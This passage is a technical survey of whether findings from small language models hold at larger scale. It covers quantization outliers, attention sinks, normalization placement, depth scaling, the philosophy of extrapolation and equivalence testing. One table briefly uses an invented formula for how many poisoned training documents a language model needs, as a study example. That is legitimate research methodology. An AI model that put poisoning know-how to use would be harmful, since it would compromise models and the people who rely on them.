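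kurtosis = mean(s⁴) / (mean(s²))²,

where s is the typical size of each dimension's activations. The result is 1 if all dimensions are equally active and approaches the width of the network if one dominates. A single dimension 20 times as large as the rest gives a kurtosis of about 91 at width 768 but only 33 at width 4,096, so the same score can mean different things in networks of different widths.

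By this measure, outliers appeared in models with only 130 million parameters. The researchers traced them to an interaction between normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal vectors, and optimizers such as AdamW, which adapt the learning rate of each weight separately. They designed an alternative block without the usual normalization layers and tried SOAP, an optimizer that works on whole matrices. Models with 125 million parameters, trained with the same learning rate and no dropout, had the following perplexities.

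| Block and optimizer | Before quantization | After 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, AdamW | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard, SOAP | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Alternative, AdamW | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Alternative, SOAP | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change prevented most of the damage. The first row also shows that a model with far fewer than 6.7 billion parameters can quantize very badly, so Ahmadian and colleagues' 410-million-parameter models must have avoided damage partly because of their training or architecture, not just their size.

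The causes also operated in a larger model. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block and stayed below 10 with the alternative, with similar loss. These models trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so the runs are much better evidence about size than about long training.

The effect of dropout is less settled. Ahmadian and colleagues found more damage at high dropout, whereas removing dropout from He and colleagues' standard model raised its kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7. The effect of a training setting may depend on the rest of the training setup, even when model size doesn't explain the difference.

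### Massive activations and attention sinks

Later work has focused on massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions of a few tokens, usually including the first token. They may have a different cause from the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found across most token positions. Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention regardless of their meaning.

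Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain the connection in four steps.

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it in much the same way whatever text follows. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously.
2. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the huge values persist until a late layer cancels them.
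3. Normalization before each attention layer shrinks the whole vector. The huge values then drown out the others, leaving almost the same vector in every text.
4. Attention heads can use this constant vector as a default target. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend somewhere.

They tested this account by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

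| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only on later positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The largest activation differs about 200-fold between the last two models, although they have the same perplexity and nearly the same size. For massive activations at least, neither parameter count nor perplexity determines how extreme they get. The weight-decay result also agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding.

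The gate in the fifth row multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current token. This lets the model reduce that output directly, so it no longer needs a sink. Extra normalization removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks, so sinks don't require massive activations.

Massive activations that seem to result from a higher parameter count could instead result from wider attention heads. When Sun and colleagues increased the width of each head from 8 to 128, the largest activation rose from 291 to 3,818. Most of the increase remained when they reduced the number of heads to compensate, with the largest activation rising from 1,205 to 3,818. Developers often give larger models wider heads, so comparing ordinary small and large models would not separate the two effects.

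Researchers disagree about whether outliers are useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they work with normalization to rescale the other activations, and that removing them without a substitute harms training. Sun and colleagues found no such harm when they added normalization, but the added normalization may itself be a substitute. Both studies found that gating can take over the outliers' role. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions of a trained model to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random dimensions. The trained model therefore relied on the outliers, but a model trained differently might not need them.

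Researchers also still disagree about the detailed mechanism. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer's normalization and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) finds that a single dimension of the input to one feed-forward block controls them, and that an earlier 2026 explanation holds for only a few models. A researcher could know which training choices prevent outliers without knowing exactly how outliers form.

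### Fewer outliers and 4-bit quantization

If outliers cause the damage, a training method that prevents them should make a model easier to quantize. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such a method in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. It combines Muon with a simpler form of normalization and an extra layer that spreads out the values from the embeddings. In 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis, a measure of outliers, was 1,819 with Adam and 0.04 with the combined method. Both models had an average benchmark score of about 41.5 before quantization. With 4-bit weights and activations, the Adam model scored 26.5 and the model trained with the combined method scored 37.9. Muon alone left kurtosis at 1,575, and its quantized model scored 29.4. The combined method still prevented outliers after a trillion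 tokens, although attention sinks remained.

Across optimizers, however, fewer outliers do not reliably mean less damage. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers and, at each size, compared models that had the same loss before 4-bit quantization. Muon produced the smallest outliers and Shampoo the largest, measured by the ratio of the largest activation to the median, but Shampoo's models were the least damaged at every size above 125 million parameters. The table gives average accuracy after quantization.

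| Parameters | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 40.23% | 41.88% |
| 125 million | 45.15% | 45.23% |
| 350 million | 49.23% | 47.42% |
| 760 million | 59.22% | 50.00% |
| 1.5 billion | 62.51% | 47.75% |

At 50 million parameters, Muon had smaller outliers and was less damaged by quantization, but at 1.5 billion parameters it was almost 15 points behind. The obvious explanation for the first result, that smaller outliers make quantization less harmful, would have led a researcher who tested only the smaller models to expect the same result at any size.

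Vlassis and colleagues attribute the failure of outlier measures to how errors spread. The error in a layer's output combines new rounding error with error inherited from earlier layers, and outlier measures capture only the new error. The smallest model had 4 layers and the largest had 25, so the hidden dependence on scale may come from depth. It may also come from tuning. Apart from the learning rate, Vlassis and colleagues chose each optimizer's settings at 50 million parameters and reused them at every size, which can put Muon at a disadvantage in wider models.

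### Long training or a falling learning rate

Two studies from 2024 proposed a different kind of scale dependence, in which quantization does more damage as a model trains on more tokens relative to its size. If so, small models would become harder to quantize the longer they train.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that the learning rate explained much of this trend. They quantized saved versions of public models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantization rose early in training, then stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply only when the developers began to lower the rate.

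They then trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at six different points. 4-bit quantization did similar damage to the resulting models, although the longest run used about eight times as many tokens as the shortest. When they repeated one of the 2024 analyses with its original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, damage increased with the number of tokens. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, damage didn't increase at 160 million parameters. It increased slowly at 70 million, so token count may still have some effect.

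Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that a lower learning rate leaves a model at a point where the error surface curves more sharply, which is much the same explanation that Rofin and colleagues gave for forgetting during fine-tuning. Curvature rose along with quantization damage in the 160-million-parameter runs, but the causal link remains a hypothesis.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' advice on learning rates appears to contradict He and colleagues'. They found that among models with similar loss, those trained at a higher peak learning rate degraded less when quantized, whereas He and colleagues found that higher rates produced more outliers. The type of quantization probably explains much of the difference. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues mainly used a method that rounds only the weights, so large activations don't determine the spacing of the quantization levels. When a method also rounds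 the activations, a higher learning rate could make the model less sensitive to each rounding error but make the errors larger.

Lowering the learning rate improves the unquantized model, so developers can't avoid the problem by keeping the rate high. Averaging the weights from several points in a run at a constant rate may be a better compromise. In the 160-million-parameter model, the averaged version had a lower loss after 3-bit quantization than any version with a lowered learning rate, although its loss before quantization was higher. Stronger weight decay also reduced the damage from quantization among models with similar loss, as Ahmadian and colleagues had found, but it had less effect than the learning rate.

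## Depth and the placement of normalization layers

One model can be several times deeper than another with the same parameter count. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained one model with 32 layers of width 1,984 and another with 179 layers of width 832. Both have about 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables. The difference in depth matters for any explanation in which a step happens once per layer.

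The best-studied example is the placement of normalization layers, which can go before or after each block of a transformer. The original placement, after the block, often gives slightly better results in shallow networks but makes deep networks much harder to train.

### Two places to normalize

Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so the same vector runs through the whole network and each block makes a change to it. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every vector the same length, √d for a network of width d. If x is the vector that enters a block F and x′ is the one that leaves, the two designs are

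- post-norm: x′ = LN(x + F(x));
- pre-norm: x′ = x + F(LN(x)).

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm. Pre-norm is now the default in most language models, according to *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026). In a post-norm network, the training signal must pass back through every normalization to reach the first layer. Pre-norm gives it a direct path that contains only additions and a single normalization at the end of the network.

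### Gradient size before training

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) derives the size of the gradients in an untrained network with L layers.

1. When a gradient passes back through a normalization, it shrinks in proportion to the length of the vector that went in.
2. In post-norm, each layer's last normalization receives a vector with an expected squared length of 3d/2, however deep the network is. The size of the last layer's gradient therefore doesn't depend on L.
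3. In pre-norm, nothing shortens the vector between layers, so its squared length grows by between d/2 and 3d/2 per layer. Its final length is roughly proportional to √L, and the last normalization shrinks the gradients by that factor.
4. In post-norm, the gradient also shrinks by a factor of √(2/3), or about 18 per cent, at each layer on its way back. At layer l this leaves a factor of (2/3)^((L−l)/2).

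The table applies these results to networks with 6 and 96 layers.

| Before training | 6 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm, last layer's gradient (6 layers = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Post-norm, first layer's gradient as a share of the last layer's | 36% | 0.0000004% |
| Pre-norm, last layer's gradient (6 layers = 1) | 1 | 0.25 |

The second row is a rough guide because it counts only the shrinkage from one normalization per layer. Each block also passes some gradient back, which can offset part of that shrinkage. Xiong and colleagues measured last-layer gradients in translation models with 6 to 14 layers each in the encoder and decoder, and the results agreed with the theory. They compared gradients across layers only in the six-layer version.

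"On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture" argues that post-norm needs warmup because, at the start of training, the gradients in its last layers are too large for a normal learning rate. With Adam and a warmup of 4,000 updates, the paper's post-norm model scored around 34 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Without warmup, it scored 8.45, while the pre-norm model still reached about 34.

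This explanation is incomplete because Adam rescales each weight's gradients, so a large gradient doesn't by itself cause a large update. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) proposed a different cause, which *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) calls the amplification effect. Post-norm networks depend more heavily on what each block adds, so the same change in the weights shifts the output further. An 18-layer post-norm model still failed with warmup extended from 8,000 updates to 32,000. By contrast, *GradInit* (2021) reports training a post-norm model without any warmup by choosing better initial weights. The problem clearly starts early in training, but it is less clear that gradient size causes it.

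### How a shallow test ranks the designs wrongly

*Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the designs on English–German translation. The layers in the table are encoder layers, which read the source sentence.

| Design | 6 layers, 62 million parameters | 6 wider layers, 211 million | 20 layers, 106 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 27.5 | 28.8 | failed to train |
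| Pre-norm | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.9 |

The model that failed had half as many parameters as the widest one, but more than three times as many layers. Someone who only made the models wider would have seen post-norm slightly ahead at both 62 and 211 million parameters, and might have concluded that its advantage didn't depend on size.

The deep models also used a higher learning rate, which may have contributed to the failure. But when Wang and colleagues gave each layer a learned combination of all earlier layers' outputs, a 25-layer post-norm model did train, and it scored 29.2. The best pre-norm model with the same change had 30 layers and scored 29.3. This suggests that the obstacle was getting the training signal through the network, and that a deep post-norm model can work well once it trains.

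Other papers report similar results. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, post-norm diverged with 7 of 15 combinations of optimizer settings, while pre-norm converged with all of them. Post-norm did better in seven of the eight combinations where both converged. *DeepNet* (2022) also found that pre-norm scored 0.5 to 1.0 BLEU points below the post-norm models that converged. The shallow experiments correctly showed which design gives better translations when both train properly, but they did not reveal that greater depth would stop post-norm from training.

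A researcher can discover this kind of problem in a small model, because a network with 96 layers of width 128 has only about 19 million parameters.

### Recovering the answer from small models

The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. As late as 2019, Nguyen and Salazar favoured it in most settings but found post-norm better for translation with plentiful data. Lourie and colleagues asked whether small, carefully tuned experiments could have given the answer.

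They first measured how much tuning small models need. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, fitted the usual formula for loss to the models of 4 to 34 million, and tested its predictions on the larger ones. This gave an accurate scaling law with 256 combinations of settings per size but not with 4 or 16. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly. When they used all their runs, the typical error at 268 million parameters was only about 0.004 bits per character. How they counted parameters made little difference, but lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error by 98 per cent.

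Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer. As reported earlier, 7.9 per cent of settings come within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1 per cent do at 134 million. A search of four random settings therefore has a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one such setting at the smaller size and a 73 per cent chance at the larger. A search that small will usually make the gain from size look too large.

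Lourie and colleagues also estimated γ, the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near its minimum. Their estimate fell towards one as models grew. If random variation between runs is negligible, the gap between the best of M random settings and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). By their calculation, a search that takes 100 runs when γ is 2 would take 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3.

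To compare normalization designs, they trained pre-norm models with 128 combinations of settings at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they used 511, 512 and 128 combinations at those sizes. Depth, one of the settings, ranged from 2 to 48 layers. By their accounting, all of this took less compute than five runs of a one-billion-parameter model.

Before comparing the designs, they checked whether the comparison would be fair:

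- The best losses followed the pattern expected near an optimum for both designs, but over a smaller range of settings for post-norm.
- Good settings became much more common with size for pre-norm and only slightly more common for post-norm, where many runs still ended at the same, worse loss.
- Models with equal loss had similar benchmark accuracy whichever design they used, so loss was a reasonable measure of quality.
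- A law fitted at 4 and 34 million parameters predicted pre-norm's loss at 134 million very well and post-norm's moderately well.

Pre-norm scaled better over the range Lourie and colleagues tested. Beyond that range, the comparison depends on E, the error that no amount of scale removes. If both designs have the same E, pre-norm's lead keeps growing with compute, but if each has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and post-norm does better. Lourie and colleagues give the crossing little weight because estimates of E varied widely even between different samples of runs. A shared E is plausible, since both designs learned from the same text, but without that assumption the small models don't establish that pre-norm's lead will continue.

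Uneven tuning may also exaggerate the trend. Post-norm had four times as many trials as pre-norm at the two smaller sizes but the same number at the largest, so its best result there is more likely to fall short of what it could achieve. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning would probably improve post-norm's law. They also compared the best models at each size regardless of depth, so their result doesn't test Xiong and colleagues' explanation. It does show that a researcher can get the practical answer from small models without knowing the mechanism.

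### Late layers that contribute little

Pre-norm has a weakness that also grows with depth. The vector gets longer as it passes through the network, which keeps the gradients small but also means that each new block changes the vector by a smaller proportion, so late layers have less influence. Under Xiong and colleagues' estimates, the last layer supplies 12 to 15 per cent of the vector's squared length in an untrained six-layer network, and about 1 per cent in an untrained 96-layer network.

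Researchers have called this the "curse of depth" since 2025. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared pre-norm models of different depths. Layers in the deeper models were less useful and more redundant, and the late layers came close to passing their input on unchanged. The models had the same width, so the deeper ones also had more parameters. *Mix-LN* (2024) gives cleaner evidence that pre-norm is responsible, because it compared two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalization. Removing most of the layers after the first did negligible damage to the pre-norm model, while in the post-norm model the later layers were more distinctive than the earlier ones.

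One remedy, described in *IMU-1* (2026), multiplies the normalized input to layer l by 1/√l, which slows the growth of the vector. Its benefit may not extend to very deep networks. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that models with this remedy got worse beyond 96 layers when every method used the same learning rate. Post-norm models diverged at 192 layers and above. Ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers and were worse at 512, although each method had only one run at that depth.

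If pre-norm models keep improving as depth increases to 256 layers, their late layers must be useful. Many small contributions can add up to a worthwhile gain, even when removing any one layer has little effect.

### Scaling each layer's contribution

Developers can also multiply every block's output by a factor that depends on the network's total depth:

x′ = x + F(LN(x)) / L^a.

The two main proposals are a = 1/2 and a = 1. The argument for a = 1/2 is that the initial weights are random, so the blocks' contributions point in unrelated directions and their squared lengths add. If each contribution has length 1/√L, the sum of all L has a length of about 1 at any depth. The smallest value of a that prevents growth with depth is 1/2, so it allows the largest contributions. Qiu and colleagues explain that its proponents chose it to make the features in different layers as diverse as possible.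 *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) found that with a = 1/2, learning rates carried over between depths in image-recognition networks.

Dey and colleagues argue for a = 1, in a method they call CompleteP. Consider a block that multiplies its input by two matrices, W₁ and then W₂. Under either rule, the learning rate is set so that each layer's update changes the vector by about 1/L. Part of this change comes from updating each matrix separately, and part from the two updates acting together. The ratio of the second part to the first scales roughly as L^(a−1). With a = 1 this ratio is constant, but with a = 1/2 it scales as 1/√L, so it falls by a factor of four as depth increases from 6 to 96 layers. The deep network then learns almost as if each block were linear in its weights, and settings tuned on a shallow network no longer suit it.

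*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reconciles the 1/√L and 1/L rules by counting the matrices in each block. If a block has only one matrix, there is no joint effect between matrices to preserve, so 1/√L is appropriate. Transformer blocks contain several matrices, and in GPT-2-style models the best learning rate stayed the same across depths under 1/L but drifted under 1/√L.

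Dey and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion. In short runs, the best learning rate stayed stable from 2 to 128 layers only under 1/L scaling. The table gives the losses of their 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Scaling of each block's output | 32 layers | 179 layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (muP) | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| 1/√L | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
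| 1/L (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

About half of the deep model's disadvantage under muP disappeared with CompleteP, so much of the apparent harm from depth came from unsuitable settings. Since 2020, many developers have followed a rule of making models about 100 times as wide as they are deep, but that rule came from experiments that didn't adjust the settings for depth. With CompleteP, a width-to-depth ratio as low as 12 kept the loss within 1 per cent of the best, compared with 39 under muP.

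The case for 1/L isn't settled. The theory behind it assumes that shallow and deep models train on the same number of tokens, but developers usually train larger models on more. The choice may also matter less with some optimizers. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) found that with its optimizer, the best learning rate stayed about the same whichever rule it used.

### Which claims depth threatens most

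A change in depth is most likely to undermine explanations in which a small effect repeats at every layer. An 18 per cent loss per layer is tolerable over six layers but could be fatal over 96. The rounding errors in the quantization experiments are similar, because each layer receives errors from the ones before it. Claims about learning rates and other training settings are also vulnerable, since a rule that works across widths can still fail when depth changes.

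Ablation results can also mislead, since removing one layer or attention head from a deep pre-norm model may do little damage simply because every component contributes little. Yin and Steinhardt guard against this by comparing with randomly chosen heads, which shows whether a head matters more than others in the same model.

Explanations based only on the training data are much safer. The share of facts that appear once in a text, for instance, is the same whether the model trained on it has 6 layers or 96. Explanations based on a circuit that needs a fixed number of layers fall in between. Induction heads need only two layers, so a deeper network can still form them, but it can also form other mechanisms that can replace them.

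## How a claim of scale independence is tested

Only evidence from a large network can establish premise 3 of the argument from mechanism, which is that the mechanism operates undisturbed in that network. But a researcher who could study the large network thoroughly enough to be sure of this would have little need for the small one. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about reasoning from animals to humans and from one society to another.

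### Steel's way out of the circle

One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. As Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where researchers know least. Steel instead proposed comparative process tracing, which has two steps:

1. Work out the mechanism in the model organism, stage by stage.
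2. Compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that affects the result.

Late stages are especially useful to compare, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes something later. If every effect has to pass through one late stage, checking that stage can replace checking everything before it.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a toxin from mould on spoiled food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are much less susceptible. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. A trial that exposed people to the toxin would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the toxin acts in each species, stage by stage. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the resulting compound very effectively, but rats and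 humans did not. The compound then bound to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which researchers found in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better guide to humans.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle. The comparison relied on studies of human material, which in their view made the rat studies redundant. Calling them redundant seems too strong, since cells in a dish can show DNA damage but not cancer, and the rat studies connected that damage to tumours. But extrapolating from rats still assumes that the same connection holds in people.

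Their other main objection is that researchers may miss a mechanism that bypasses the bottleneck. Doctors expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack, but two of these drugs triggered a harmful mechanism that nobody had foreseen. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5 per cent of those who took either drug died of cardiac arrest or an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with 1.2 per cent of those who took a placebo.

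Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, adds that the method works better for explaining what has already happened than for predicting the effect of something new. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so researchers could look for its traces. By contrast, free bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them up, and in some places people use them for fishing. Data from a region that has never had bed nets can't show how people there would use them.

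Both situations arise with neural networks. Anyone with access to an existing large model's weights can check whether it relies on induction heads. But models trained with an old optimizer provide little evidence about how a large model would turn out with a new one. Small models are useful in either case, because researchers can train hundreds of them to work out a mechanism, then check a few critical stages at the larger size.

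### Measure the intermediate quantities

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four strategies in drug research and concludes that extrapolation is more reliable when researchers show more directly that the model and the target share a mechanism. For a neural network, this means measuring both the outcome and each step of the explanation at every size. Kosson and colleagues did this for muP and found that the alignment ratio soon stopped depending on width, even though learning rates transferred well.

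Researchers first have to specify what should stay the same across models. Trott lists five possibilities: components may perform the same function, form at the same point in training, occupy the same position, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to the same geometric structure in the weights or activations. Previous-token heads formed at consistent points in training across the Pythia models, but their positions were much less consistent. A single curve that ignored model size explained 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly these heads attended to the previous token during training. Yet the differences between sizes described earlier were statistically significant, so a good overall fit doesn't establish size independence.

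Comparing lists of components is less informative. Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer* proposes matching circuits across three sizes of GPT-2 by the role and relative depth of their components. It treats an overlap above 70 per cent as a sign that the circuit is independent of scale, and an overlap below 30 per cent as a sign that it is probably an artefact of model size. It does not justify these cut-offs.

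*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows why low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. It extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using sets of common and rare tokens. Circuits from the same model contained different connections but worked about as well on each other's tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most token sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. If two circuits from one model can have different connections and perform the same computation, so can circuits from models of different sizes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis, since an algorithm may stay the same while the components that implement it change.

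Measurement alone can show that a stage is present, but not that the model depends on it. For example, Trott's measure records where a head attends but not what it contributes to the prediction.

### Intervene on the supposed cause

Researchers can test whether a model depends on a stage of the mechanism by altering that stage in models of several sizes and checking whether the outcome changes as predicted. Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and found that they mattered less for few-shot accuracy in larger models, although the heads were still present.

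The prediction should specify the direction and size of the change, and which other quantities should stay the same. Otherwise, too many explanations fit the result. For example, if removing a component lowers accuracy, the component might compute the answer, or it might only supply a signal that other components need.

A small effect is also ambiguous, because later components can partly compensate for one that researchers have disabled. Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a song region in the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. If large networks compensate more than small ones, ablation will underestimate a component's importance more as models grow, so the test's accuracy will itself depend on scale.

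Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. An audit of 30 papers by two human coders found the same, although some of its other counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu propose that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. For a claim about scale, a good assumption to test is that ablation is equally disruptive at every model size.

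### Vary one axis of scale at a time

Suppose an outcome y depends on parameters N and training tokens D as

y = c × N^p × D^q.

If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, and y is proportional to N^(p+q). The experiment can then estimate only the sum p + q. A sum of zero could mean that neither parameters nor data matter, or that their effects cancel, and more compute-optimal runs can't distinguish the two.

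A factorial design solves this by testing every combination of the chosen values. The table uses the invented formula from the discussion of poisoned documents, in which the number of documents needed rises with the amount of data and falls with model size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed if neither matters | Documents needed if the effects cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 150 | 150 |
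| 1 billion | 200 billion | 150 | 267 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 150 | 84 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 150 | 150 |

Both explanations predict the same results for the compute-optimal runs in the first and last rows, but different results for the runs in the two middle rows. Each middle run takes about a tenth of the compute of the last, so adding both raises the total by only about 20 per cent. Souly and colleagues partly tested this with their half-data and double-data runs, which varied the data at a fixed model size.

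Doing all four runs also tests whether the two factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. In the last column, ten times as much data multiplies the number of documents by 1.78 at both model sizes, so there is no interaction. If it had multiplied the number by 1.78 in the small model and by 3 in the large one, an experimenter who skipped the last run would have predicted 150 documents for it, when the actual number would have been about 250.

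Experimenters can vary width, depth, batch size and learning rate as well as parameters and tokens. Each additional factor with two values doubles the number of combinations, so five such factors need 32 runs. Experimenters can run a carefully chosen subset, but then they have to assume that some factors don't interact. A factorial experiment on small models also can't show that p and q stay the same at much larger sizes.

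### Tune every size separately

Even a complete factorial experiment can mislead if the training settings suit some models better than others. When Dey and colleagues compared networks with 32 and 179 layers, a rule that adjusted the settings for depth removed about half of the deeper network's disadvantage.

Tuning takes the least compute in the smallest models, where it also matters most. Lourie and colleagues show that a tuning error at the smallest or largest size tilts the fitted trend, while an error near the middle of the range affects it less, so an experimenter can tune the middle sizes less thoroughly. They derive the best division of a compute budget from these facts but leave testing it to future work.

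Tuning the settings separately for each model size shows whether the best models of each size behave alike. But a developer who plans to train a large model with a small model's settings needs to know how the large model behaves with those settings, even if they aren't the best. Tuning can also alter the mechanism under study. For example, if the best batch size grows with the amount of data, tuning it at each size will change when induction heads form. Reporting results for both shared and tuned settings would show how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

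### Predict a larger run before seeing it

A researcher who already knows the result for a large model can unintentionally choose a formula that fits it. Predicting the result in advance prevents this, provided the prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the claim that loss follows a power law meets this standard. The claim that new abilities will emerge unpredictably does not, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

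A good example from particle physics is *Predict before you train* (2026), which fitted a formula to the best runs at 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, then predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26 per cent and the largest was 0.66 per cent. If loss changes slowly with compute, even a poor forecast can have a small percentage error, so it helps to compare these errors with the error from predicting no improvement. Among the language-model cases, Lourie and colleagues' pre-norm formula also predicted results at a held-out size well.

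Success at a task is often harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. Small models often score near the minimum on a task, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the questions so that even small models get some of them right. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, it predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 operations on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9 per cent. A standard formula fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

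Researchers who can't train a larger model can backtest a formula by fitting it to the smaller models in an existing family and checking how well it predicts the largest. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) did this for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, and unreliable otherwise. A backtest is weaker evidence than an advance prediction because the researchers can see the largest model's result while they choose the formula.

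A correct prediction also doesn't confirm the mechanism if a rival explanation predicts the same thing. In the table above, a compute-optimal run with 100 billion parameters would again need 150 documents under both explanations. A smaller run, with 10 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, would be a much better test because one explanation predicts 150 documents and the other 84.

### The statistics of "no effect of size"

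Claims of scale independence often rest on a failure to find a statistically significant effect of size. Suppose a researcher measures an outcome in many models, fits a straight line to its logarithm against the logarithm of parameter count, and finds a slope of 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.12. The interval includes zero, so the effect isn't significant. But a slope of b means that a hundredfold increase in parameters multiplies the outcome by 100^b, so the interval is compatible with anything from a 31 per cent fall to a 74 per cent rise.

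The range widens with distance from the data, and for a thousandfold increase it runs from 0.58 to 2.29. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasts of loss, where uncertainty in the exponent widens the range in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs. Both calculations assume that the trend stays straight, so the true uncertainty is larger.

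Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher decides in advance the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. For example, the researcher might treat any change between a factor of 0.8 and a factor of 1.25 as negligible over the next hundredfold increase in scale. The log-log slope would then have to lie between −0.048 and 0.048.

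The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against a slope below −0.048 and the other against a slope above 0.048. The researcher can claim equivalence if both tests reject at the 5 per cent level, which happens exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. In the example, that interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.10, so the study has not shown whether size matters.

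*Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression* (Campbell, 2020) extends equivalence tests to effects measured in standard deviations, which helps when variables have arbitrary units. For model size, a margin given as a multiple of the outcome is easier to interpret because it shows directly how wrong the extrapolation could be.

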